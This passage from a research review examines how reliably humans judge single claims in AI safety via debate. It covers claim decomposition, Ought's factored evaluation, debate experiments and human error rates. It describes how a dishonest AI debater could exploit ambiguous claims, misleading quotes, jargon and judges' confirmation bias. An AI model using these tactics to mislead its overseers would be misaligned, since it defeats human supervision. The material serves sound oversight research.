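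Depending on the extraction method and search engine, the two versions got opposite verdicts for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. For another 7% to 10%, each version had support in its own search results, but the short version's results did not support the full version. For example, a search for "Miller has been described as an architect" might turn up a designer of buildings, when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy. Each version was searched separately, so some of the opposite verdicts probably come from differences in the search results rather than from the missing context.

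Metropolitansky and Larson also argue that people can't reliably tell from a claim's wording whether it is self-contained. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but if Smith said this about electric vehicles and opposes regulation elsewhere, a fact-checker could find good evidence that the claim is false. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" looks incomplete because it doesn't name the court, yet only one court fits. A leaf judge could therefore lack important context without noticing.

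Other studies give very different rates, partly because they measure different things. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. A language model read each statement without its source document and classified it as verifiable, ambiguous or unverifiable. Removing the ambiguous and unverifiable statements cut the collection by about 42%. One removed statement was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" refers to. The 42% figure depends on the model's judgment, and many of the statements may never have been meant to stand alone, because the benchmarks supply a document with each one.

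Some examples remained ambiguous even with the document available. After filtering and balancing the collection, Seo and colleagues had 1,749 examples. They used AI models to pick out 344 suspicious ones, and two people examined each by hand. They found 159 ambiguous examples, or 9.1% of the collection, and another 117 with the wrong label. The true share could be higher, because nobody checked the rest by hand. The most common cause of ambiguity was an incomplete or indirect source document, followed by vague wording, missing background knowledge and doubts about rounding.

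Newer systems do better at the narrower task of replacing pronouns and other loose references. Liu and colleagues used the same 2026 model to test three extraction methods on biographies and long answers. Two AI judges rated between 91% and 99% of the extracted claims as self-contained. However, a claim didn't count as a failure if the original text was ambiguous, and in a debate the dishonest side may have made that text ambiguous on purpose. In *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, people checked how a system had split 120 passages and found problems in 11. Five were slight changes of meaning and two were references the system had failed to resolve. Most of the problems were minor and barely affected the final scores.

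Adding context doesn't always lead people to the same reading. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) describes annotators who disagreed about medical claims from social media, such as a patient's statement that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some took this to mean relieving menstrual symptoms, and others skipping menstruation. The researchers supplied structured descriptions to narrow what the claims meant, but the annotators still struggled to agree.

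Experts checking news claims for *NewsBench* (2026) had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. One disputed claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A reader can treat that as a loose summary or as a false statement, and more background wouldn't settle how strictly to read it.

Fact-checkers usually work with text that nobody wrote to exploit an ambiguity. A dishonest debater would look for ambiguous claims and steer the dispute towards them, so such claims could be much more common among leaf claims than in ordinary text. But an honest debater can ask the opponent what a claim means, whereas a fact-checker can rarely ask the writer. None of these studies shows how many ambiguous claims would remain after cross-examination.

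Splitting a claim can also make checking less accurate when the evidence is already at hand. Liu and colleagues compared splitting with giving a model the whole claim and its evidence at once. With their main model, checking whole claims scored 86.2 out of 100 on a combined accuracy measure, while three methods that split claims scored 81.1 to 85.9. The gap was wider with a smaller model, at 87.6 against 81.5 to 83.5. Their own method was often too strict because it rejected the whole claim if it rejected any subclaim.

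*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting a claim into subclaims improved accuracy on one dataset when every subclaim came with its own evidence, raising the score by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the original claim's evidence beside every subclaim made almost no difference. On another dataset, adding subclaims without matching evidence lowered the score by about 0.07. A leaf judge would likewise need evidence about the leaf claim itself, which may differ from the evidence for the original question.

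## What happens when each step goes to a different person?

In what Ought called factored evaluation, a different person judges each step of an argument without seeing the other steps, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. William Saunders, Ben Rachbach and colleagues at Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). People built and judged the arguments without any AI systems, so the experiment directly measured how well a person can check a step without its context.

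### Film reviews cut into steps

Each argument was about one review by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The same expert then built a small argument tree supporting the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. Another expert added rebuttals, which could only be quotes.

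Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting quotes and rebuttal quotes, up to 200 characters of each. At depth 2, the tree had subclaims between the claim and the quotes, and judges split the work. Some had to assume the subclaims were true and say how likely that made the main claim. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and said how likely it was to be true.

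A tree passed only if judges accepted every step. This rule is good at catching false claims, but it can also reject many true ones. For example, if judges accept each sound step 80% of the time, independently of the others, a true claim with four steps passes only 41% of the time.

Ought built 51 trees and got at least four judgments on every step for 49 of them. Of those 49 trees, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. They had 207 steps at depth 2, and the judges made 2,722 judgments over all three depths.

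### How often the verdicts were right

The judges gave probabilities, which the team turned into verdicts using two settings, a percentile and a threshold. The percentile determined which value to take from a step's judgments. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 1st is almost the lowest. The step passed if that value exceeded the threshold.

The team picked both settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%. Recall is the share of true claims that judges accept, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

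| What judges saw | Claims accepted | False acceptances | False rejections | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (depth 0) | 2 of 51 | 0 | 23 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotes (depth 1) | 11 of 51 | 2 | 16 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| One step of a larger tree (depth 2) | 11 of 49 | 1 | 14 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The top row shows how much the fitting inflates the results. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Yet with the fitted settings their precision was perfect, because only two claims were accepted and both were true.

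At depth 2, the judges got 34 of 49 claims right, nine more than they would have by rejecting every claim (51%). The evidence clearly helped, but Ought could not tell whether depth 2 was better than depth 1.

The best settings at depth 2 were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. An average tree had about 32 judgments, and practically all of them had to be above 23% for the tree to pass. Such a strict rule worked because the judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. They also disagreed widely about the same step, so the choice of settings mattered a lot:

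| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

With the median and a 75% threshold, judges accepted only a quarter of the true claims, and four in ten of the claims they accepted were false. Someone choosing the settings in advance might easily have chosen these.

### Why judges accepted false claims

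To study the mistakes, the team used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They counted 9 false acceptances and 12 false rejections, which makes 57% of the verdicts right. (The 59% in the table implies eight false acceptances.) Many trees had more than one problem:

| Mistake | Cause | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance (9) | Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| | A single step was too complex | 8 |
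| | The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | The main claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| | The rebuttal quotes were poorly chosen | 2 |
| False rejection (12) | The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
| | It was unclear whether the main claim was true | 5 |
| | The tree did not give clear enough evidence | 3 |
| | A claim was vague or poorly defined | 3 |
| | A subclaim was too specific | 3 |

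In eight of the 21 mistakes, the right answer was in doubt. The right answers were one expert's opinion of what a review meant, so the expert may have been wrong in some of the cases counted as judges' errors.

The most important problem for debate is that a quote can mislead when read without the rest of the review. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but a judge who saw only the quotes could reasonably think they were teenagers.

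In Ought's description of this pattern, the false claim is more than 60% likely given the quote alone, but less than 10% likely given the quote and the rest of the review. To move a judge that far, from odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the claim to 9 to 1 against, a rebuttal has to be at least 13.5 times as likely to appear in the review if the claim is false as if it is true.

The review contained such evidence, for instance that one of the activists was a college graduate. But the experts found it hard to convey this within the 200-character limit on quotes. A 300-character quote would have been enough for some claims, but for others the relevant context was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

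This can happen even when everyone reasons well. The judge can weigh the two quotes correctly and still accept a false claim, so more careful judges would not fix the problem. A debate might fix it, because the honest debater could write that one of the activists has a degree and let the opponent dispute it. The team proposed something similar, in which the expert could write rebuttals as claims in their own words, and those claims could have their own supporting quotes and rebuttals.

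In other trees, the judges did reason badly. One claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history and its criticism of communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. These subclaims don't show that the reviewer was glad about the political message in particular, though they sound convincing. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic take on history.

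The judges could have spotted this gap without reading the review, but they missed it. The rebuttal couldn't point it out, because no quote from a film review would describe a gap in someone else's argument. The OpenAI physics team had the same problem with subclaims that were each correct but misleading together.

### Why judges rejected true claims

Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 false rejections. The low recall therefore partly measures how well people construct arguments.

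Some true claims were also hard to support with short quotes. One reviewer showed that they liked a film about a woman called Ruth by describing her bad days. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. No single sentence is much evidence that the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Ought expected larger trees to help here. A larger tree could include more of these details, but someone would still have to judge what they show together.

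### Ten minutes or 650 characters at a time

The film-review experiment was simpler than the ones before it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge had to find out what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other was trying to deceive the judge, but neither could misquote the text.

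The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question became a new task for a new judge, who had to choose between the two experts' answers and could ask further questions. This continued until a judge decided without asking any.

Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. The team had expected players to discover good ways to split questions through practice, but many of their strategies suited only these rules and music reviews. Skilled players still sometimes misread questions or texts. The trees also got far too large. Work on one tree lasted more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never reached an answer. The team then had the two experts agree on a single path to explore and concede the rest, which is close to recursion in debate.

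*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes an even earlier experiment in which people wrote programs in relay. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that require programming. Each programmer had ten minutes and then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem.

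The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, whereas a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. On one problem, a mistake in one line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people, probably because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies, so Goldhaber and Evans don't conclude that relay work is much less efficient in general.

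### Summarizing books from the bottom up

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried splitting on a much larger scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They wanted to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to summarize whole novels. Checking summaries directly was very expensive because a person took more than twelve hours to read a book.

They divided each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People rated summaries at each level by comparing them with the text they were made from, which at the higher levels was a set of earlier summaries. Rating a summary or writing a sample one took a person less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read a book and summarize it.

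The model produced plausible summaries of books it had never seen. In a test on 40 popular books from 2020, raters gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, a score they also gave to some human summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single level. A rater at a higher level checked the new summary only against the summaries below it, so if one of those was wrong, the rater couldn't tell, and the error passed up the tree. Wu and colleagues thought that letting raters look things up in the original book might have helped, but the models of the time couldn't take in enough text.

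Some errors came directly from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The model, working from the passage and summaries of earlier parts of the book, wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance.

Longer passages would probably fix that example. The problem seems harder to fix in a detective novel where a small detail in chapter two turns out to matter in chapter thirty, or in a novel where resentment builds through dozens of hints, each too minor for a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues left open which tasks can be split at all.

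### When splitting helps

Showing people everything at once also has problems. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) looked at AI-written summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. Under a strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Five AI judges each rated the individual sentences. On two of the four collections of summaries, people's verdicts matched the average sentence rating better than they matched the strict rule, regardless of which judge's ratings were used. On the other two, this was true for three of the five judges.

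The share of summaries that people had passed but all five AI judges objected to ranged from 2% to 40%, counting cases where the judges objected to different sentences. A person then checked 78 sentences that all five had flagged and found that 61 were unsupported. Checking one sentence at a time would have exposed many of these errors. But the person checking had the full source document, while the judges of the film reviews saw only quotes.

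AI checkers can make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a claim stated that a gene variant increases production of one protein, changes another, and causes certain neurons to degenerate. A model accepted the claim as a whole, although the evidence contradicted the last part. When it judged the three parts separately, it rejected only the last one.

Splitting can work very well when a step needs little context. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gives each call to a language model a single step and only the information needed for it. The system discards answers whose form suggests a mistake and corrects errors as it goes. Any of the million steps could fail, but they are so small and uniform that the system can check each one with little computation.

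*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites earlier work on why splitting works for some tasks and not others. When AI models process a long text in pieces, errors come from connections between the pieces, from confusion that grows with the amount of text, and from combining the results. Splitting helps if confusion grows quickly with length and the connections are manageable. The ledger is ideal for splitting because half of the entries can be added up without looking at the other half. The review is harder to split because the meaning of "brats" depends on other paragraphs.

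Someone also has to decide how to split up the task. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) tested AI systems that break up tasks by following examples written by people. Without the examples, scores fell by 70% on average, and written instructions on how to split tasks did not make up for their absence. The models tested included Llama-3.3-70B, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models may need less help.

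A different approach splits the work by expertise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with questions that no single expert can answer. It uses complementary labels, in which an expert only rules out a wrong answer. With enough of these labels, one can estimate an AI system's overall accuracy without knowing the full answer to every question. But ruling out one answer usually won't settle a particular leaf claim.

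### Wentworth's objection

Researchers still propose splitting up work that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses dividing such tasks into easier subtasks, having people check each one, and using their judgments to assess the main task. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this is mostly hopeless, because the problems that matter rarely split into pieces that people can handle in isolation. Wentworth argued in deliberately one-sided terms and called this an intuition rather than a considered view.

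The main evidence comes from ordinary work. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew contract law would end up with a much better contract than the two would produce together. The same problem arises when a designer who can't code works with a programmer who doesn't quite understand the design. Companies have long had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but they haven't found a general solution.

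Wentworth accepts that some things split well, such as factory production, and is more hopeful about mathematics. But a safety method based on splitting has to work for nearly every problem it is used on, including all the subproblems, because a single problem that can't be split may ruin the result.

Other researchers replied that human organisations are a poor guide because employees and departments have conflicting interests, whereas copies of one AI system could all work towards the same goal. Wentworth answered that startups of about twenty people who mostly want the same thing still have serious trouble coordinating. A better reply, which Wentworth accepted, is that teaching an elaborate procedure for dividing work to every member of a large organisation takes a lot of effort, but an AI system with many copies has to learn it only once.

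Debate also requires less of people than these examples suggest. Both debaters know the whole argument. The judge has little context but only has to check one claim about a contract or program, not write part of it. This removes much of the difficulty of the relay experiment, in which every new player had to work out what to do next. Part of the lawyer problem remains, because a business owner asked whether one clause is acceptable may need to know what the other clauses say, and may not know which of them to ask about.

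The film-review results are also weak evidence against debate. The trees had only one to five steps, the judges had little training, and their instructions changed slightly during the experiment. Nobody chose which step to put to a judge. In a debate, a strong honest opponent would have focused on the gap in the argument about the Chinese ban and explained it plainly.

But a strong dishonest debater would also have built better arguments for the false claims. Ought acknowledges that its experts might have been worse at supporting false claims than true ones, which would have made the judges' task easier. The claims were also unusually simple. The experts were told to choose ones that a small tree could support, and the claims stayed close to what the reviews said.

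The team hoped to move on to trees of depth 5 and to claims about whole collections of books, but it ended its factored evaluation work and turned to Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts. The researcher Wei Dai wrote in a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the further experiments.

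## How often were human judges wrong in debate experiments?

Ought's judges saw one step at a time and had nobody to point out what was missing. In most other experiments with human judges, the judges followed a whole debate and then chose between two answers. They chose the wrong answer in 12% to 42% of debates, depending on the study, but they caused only some of those mistakes.

Four studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues asked about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues used ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges gave these shares of wrong answers:

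| Study | Debaters | Before any argument | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 26% | 16% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 37% | 40% | 30% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 59% | 51% | 42% |

### Stories the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues had 19 people take turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were students on New York University's debate team, and most of the others were researchers on the project. They produced 154 debates and 96 consultancies.

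After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. After two extra rounds, a judge who put 90% on the right answer scored −0.25, and one who put 90% on the wrong answer scored −3.42. Although this rule heavily penalized confident mistakes, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Some leaves in the OpenAI physics trees needed a judge who could be at least 99% sure.

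Some judges were much better than others. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them, where average judges would have made five or six. Picking them out after seeing the results slightly overstates how good they were. Each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time.

Some questions had no clear right answer, so even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%. Debaters who had read the stories sometimes doubted the answer marked as correct, and the researchers used their ratings to estimate that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%. On that estimate, unclear questions account for up to half of the 16% error rate.

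Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. They collected 953 verdicts from 21 trained judges on 47 questions, across debate and consultancy. In the debates, judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters between rounds or only read the finished transcript.

These judges were less confident than their accuracy warranted. When the researchers dropped verdicts on finished debates that the judge was less than 75% sure of, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges on the same question, with more weight on confident verdicts, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This suggests that many of the mistakes were random errors, but the researchers couldn't tell whether combining verdicts had evened out differences between judges or between the debates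 they read.

### Whose mistake was it?

Both teams read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes. A wrong verdict could have several causes. The published percentages correspond to 24 wrong debates in the first study and about 57 in the second. A dash means the team did not report that cause for debates.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
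|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | | |
| Missed a clear argument or piece of evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Followed a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Misread the question | 17% | – |
| Stopped after one round, or right after changing sides | 33% | – |
| Went by superficial behaviour | 13% | – |
| Fell for rhetoric and style | 8% | – |
| Reasoned badly | – | 2% |
| Chose the wrong answer by accident | – | 4% |
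| **Honest debater** | | |
| Left out or chose poor evidence | 46% | 67% |
| Did not answer the opponent's arguments | 21% | 26% |
| **Question** | | |
| Was faulty | 13% | – |
| Had an answer that was hard to show with quotes | – | 26% |
| Had an answer that was only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |

We can learn little from the debaters' mistakes about how well people judge leaf claims, and some of the judges' mistakes don't apply to leaf claims either. A leaf judge can't end the debate too early, and a bare claim has little style to sway them. The remaining causes of error are inattention, false intuitions, misreadings, bad reasoning and accidents.

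These causes overlap, so the tables give a range for the share of wrong debates that involved judge error. In Khan's study, 25% of the wrong debates involved inattention. The total is 25% if the other three kinds of judge error occurred only in those debates, and 36% if no debate had more than one kind. Since 12% of all debates ended in a wrong verdict, these errors contributed to wrong verdicts in 3% to 4% of all debates. In Michael's study, the same calculation gives 38% to 83% of the wrong debates, or 6% to 13% of all debates.

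These estimates assume that the researchers labelled the causes correctly. They count a debate in full even if the honest debater was partly to blame, which pushes them up. But they leave out every debate in which the judge made a mistake and still chose the right answer, which pushes them down.

In about two of Khan's roughly 475 debates, the judge's written explanation supported one answer but the judge selected the other. Such accidents are rare, but they could happen even with the easiest leaf claim, since someone who reads the right figure in a ledger can still press the wrong button.

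### Judges with opinions of their own

Rahman and colleagues wanted judges who already had opinions about the subject, which hardly anyone has about an obscure science-fiction story. They surveyed 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges said whether a claim was true, followed three rounds of debate between two GPT-4o debaters with access to sources, and answered again. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

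Over 448 debates, mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64% to 71%, and sceptics' from 62% to 69%. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. But judges who were more than 80% confident were often overconfident.

The claims in this study were single sentences, as short as most leaf claims, and people still misjudged 37% of them before the debate. A short claim can be hard to judge if the judge doesn't know the subject and has no record to look at.

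Carro and colleagues gave each participant one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. One side might argue that American policy in the 1970s held back an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other that the policy only supported exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

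In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is within the range expected from guessing, which would give about 46 right answers. This group also happened to start unusually low. People in the consultancy condition started at 51% and ended at 49%.

More confident judges were right more often. The researchers combined this group with another that had also read debates, and 61% of the combined group's verdicts were right. Accuracy was 74% among judges who were at least 75% confident. It was only slightly higher, at 75%, among the 28% of judges who were at least 85% confident, so a quarter of their verdicts were still wrong.

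Voting helped less than it had with the stories. Group votes weighted by confidence were correct 46% of the time before the debate and 65% after it. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63% before people talked to each other and 62% afterwards. Combining votes removes mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but not those that most of the group shares.

The biggest difference from the story experiments is probably the evidence judges had. Khan's judges knew that the quotes marked as verified were genuine, and 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotes. Carro's experiment had no source text to quote from, so judges had to choose between two fluent accounts of an unfamiliar subject. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

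### Same facts, different wording

A judge can also be swayed when the evidence stays the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, only one of whom was guilty. The researchers then lengthened one side's arguments, added jargon, added logical fallacies, or changed the order so that the first thing the judge read would carry extra weight. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect.

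The analysis covered verdicts from 369 people, each of whom judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That shift is measured from a neutral midpoint, so switching the rewriting from one side to the other changed the share of votes by about 17 points. Each of the four methods seemed to shift verdicts by 7 to 11 points, but the groups were too small to confirm any of these effects separately.

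The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. The effect is therefore larger than clumsy rhetoric would produce, but it may be smaller than a debater trained against human judges could achieve.

Some of these methods would work less well on a leaf judge, because one sentence has little room for padding or a misleading order. But a single sentence can still contain jargon or a false dilemma.

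### Looking for evidence and finding agreement

In the debate experiments, an opponent was always there to object. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people check an AI system's answer without an opponent. They began with a well-known 2022 finding by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that people chatting with an AI model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone.

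Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts of a factual knowledge test that people whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people whose final answer was wrong. People who sent no messages did best. The odds of a right answer were 7% lower for each additional message.

This pattern fits a simple strategy in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise trust the model. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody catches an error in the model's reasoning. People probably also talk longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that they used this strategy. The pattern did not appear in the reading test, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story and could rarely have known the answer themselves.

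The team then ran two experiments of its own. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who talked to it. A second group also read one AI-written argument for each answer and scored 73%, which was not clearly different from the model alone.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability, saw GPT-4's answer, gave another probability, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

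The people with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting them all without any research would have worked about as well.

The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a sign that it was right. The suggestions on GPT-4's list were often unhelpful. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

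Treating missing counter-evidence as support is more reasonable in a debate, because a capable opponent would have produced the counter-evidence if it existed. This works only if the opponent knows where to find it. A leaf judge who checks a claim alone is in much the same position as the freelancers, especially if the judge knows which answer the AI system originally gave and expects it to be right. Such a judge would make systematic errors, mostly by accepting what the system said when it was wrong.

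### Choosing better judges

The OpenAI physics team first planned to show debate transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. According to the *Writeup*, the team worried about the quality of the workers' verdicts, even with screening, because workers tried to finish as fast as possible. According to *Debate update*, the team introduced its screening test after workers from another service, Positly, also judged poorly.

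Neither document gives accuracy figures from before and after the test, so we can't tell how much the test helped. Free-form debate had failed even with clever judges, so good judges clearly weren't enough on their own.

Khan and colleagues cut their group from 30 judges to 21, based on how often judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They didn't use the right answers because a real overseer wouldn't have them. This filtering should remove careless judges, but a mistake that most judges share would look like agreement.

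Workers with perfect approval records don't always pay attention. Liu and colleagues accepted only workers whose previous clients had approved all of their work, and offered a bonus for naming the right culprit. They still excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute.

Selecting judges probably works best against inattention, the most common judge error in both story experiments. It would help less with the problem Recchia's team found. Their freelancers had already completed a smaller version of the task and spent 20 minutes on each question, but they lacked the knowledge to recognise evidence against the answer.

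### From whole debates to single claims

The differences between judging a whole debate and judging a leaf claim push the error rate in both directions:

| In the experiments | Judging a leaf claim would probably be |
|---|---|
| Honest debaters often failed to show the best evidence | Easier, if the judge can see the evidence |
| Some questions had no clear right answer | Easier, if the claim is precise |
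| Judges often had to follow 600 to 1,000 words | Easier |
| Judges could discount one doubtful point and rely on the others | Harder |
| Judges could see what each statement was meant to support | Harder |
| In the story experiments, software confirmed that quotes were genuine | Harder, if the judge has to find or verify the evidence |
| Researchers often trained or screened the judges | Harder for unselected people |

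The error rate inferred for individual points also depends heavily on how the judge combines them into a verdict. Suppose a debate contains three points, the judge misjudges each one independently with the same probability, and nothing else goes wrong. If the verdict is right only when the judge gets all three points right, a 12% error rate for whole debates means the judge misjudges about 4% of individual points. If the judge goes by the majority of the three, the same 12% means misjudging about 22% of them.

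## How often do people err on short, simple checks?

Verdicts on whole debates leave the error rate for individual claims very uncertain, so we need evidence about single judgments. Researchers in other fields have counted errors in such judgments. None used leaf claims from a debate, but some of their tasks are similar.

The best records of errors in routine actions come from nuclear power. Preischl and Hellmich (*Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants*, 2013) counted how often staff performed certain tasks and how often they failed. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists these results alongside error rates from aviation and psychology. Panko (*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 1999) asked students to find planted errors in a spreadsheet. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language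 inference*, 2015) measured how often people agree on whether one sentence follows from another. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*FindTheFlaws*, 2025) had doctors, lawyers, programmers and speakers of Lojban look for errors in AI-written arguments.

The table runs roughly from the easiest kind of check to the hardest:

| Check | People and conditions | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out one routine step | Trained plant staff, familiar tasks | About 0.1% | Preischl and Hellmich |
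| Repeat a spoken message | Pilots, from memory, 5 items | 3.6% | NRC |
| Read a dial | Pilots in a centrifuge, good light | 7% | NRC |
| Find errors in a spreadsheet | Students working alone | 37% of errors missed | Panko |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Online workers | 11% differ from the majority | Bowman and colleagues |
| Decide whether a document supports a statement | Published fact-checking labels | At least 6.7% wrong | Seo and colleagues |
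| Decide whether a short program works | Programmers, using test inputs | 2% | Recchia and colleagues |
| Decide whether an explanation of a program is right | Programmers | 8% | Recchia and colleagues |
| Judge one sentence of a legal argument | One lawyer | 18% of flawed and 4% of sound sentences | Recchia and colleagues |
| Judge one sentence about Lojban grammar | One expert speaker | 13% of flawed and 1% of sound sentences | Recchia and colleagues |
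| Judge one sentence of a surgical argument | Majority of three clinicians | 10% of flawed and 9% of sound sentences | Recchia and colleagues |
| Judge an AI answer to a hard medical question | One clinician | 56% of flawed and 8% of sound answers | Recchia and colleagues |

### Reading a value or carrying out a step

Staff made 14 errors in about 16,000 attempts at the five kinds of task that the NRC lists from the German study. The errors included forgetting to operate a valve and choosing the wrong control from several within reach.

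This is probably close to the best people can do. The NRC picked tasks that staff had performed more than 1,000 times and left out cases with a known cause of error. The reporting system may also have missed mistakes that someone corrected in time. The NRC presents the figures as examples and advises against using them in real assessments.

A judge who looks up entry 700 in a clearly printed ledger might do about as well, but people don't always read numbers this reliably. The pilots in the centrifuge misread 7% of dials at twice normal gravity in good light and 50% in near darkness.

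Engineers use figures like these in human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely a person is to fail at a task. They start with a base rate for the type of task and adjust it for the conditions. The NRC published a draft handbook for an early method, THERP, in 1980. HEART, a British method from the same decade, uses a base rate of 0.04% for a completely familiar and highly practised task, and 9% for a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention.

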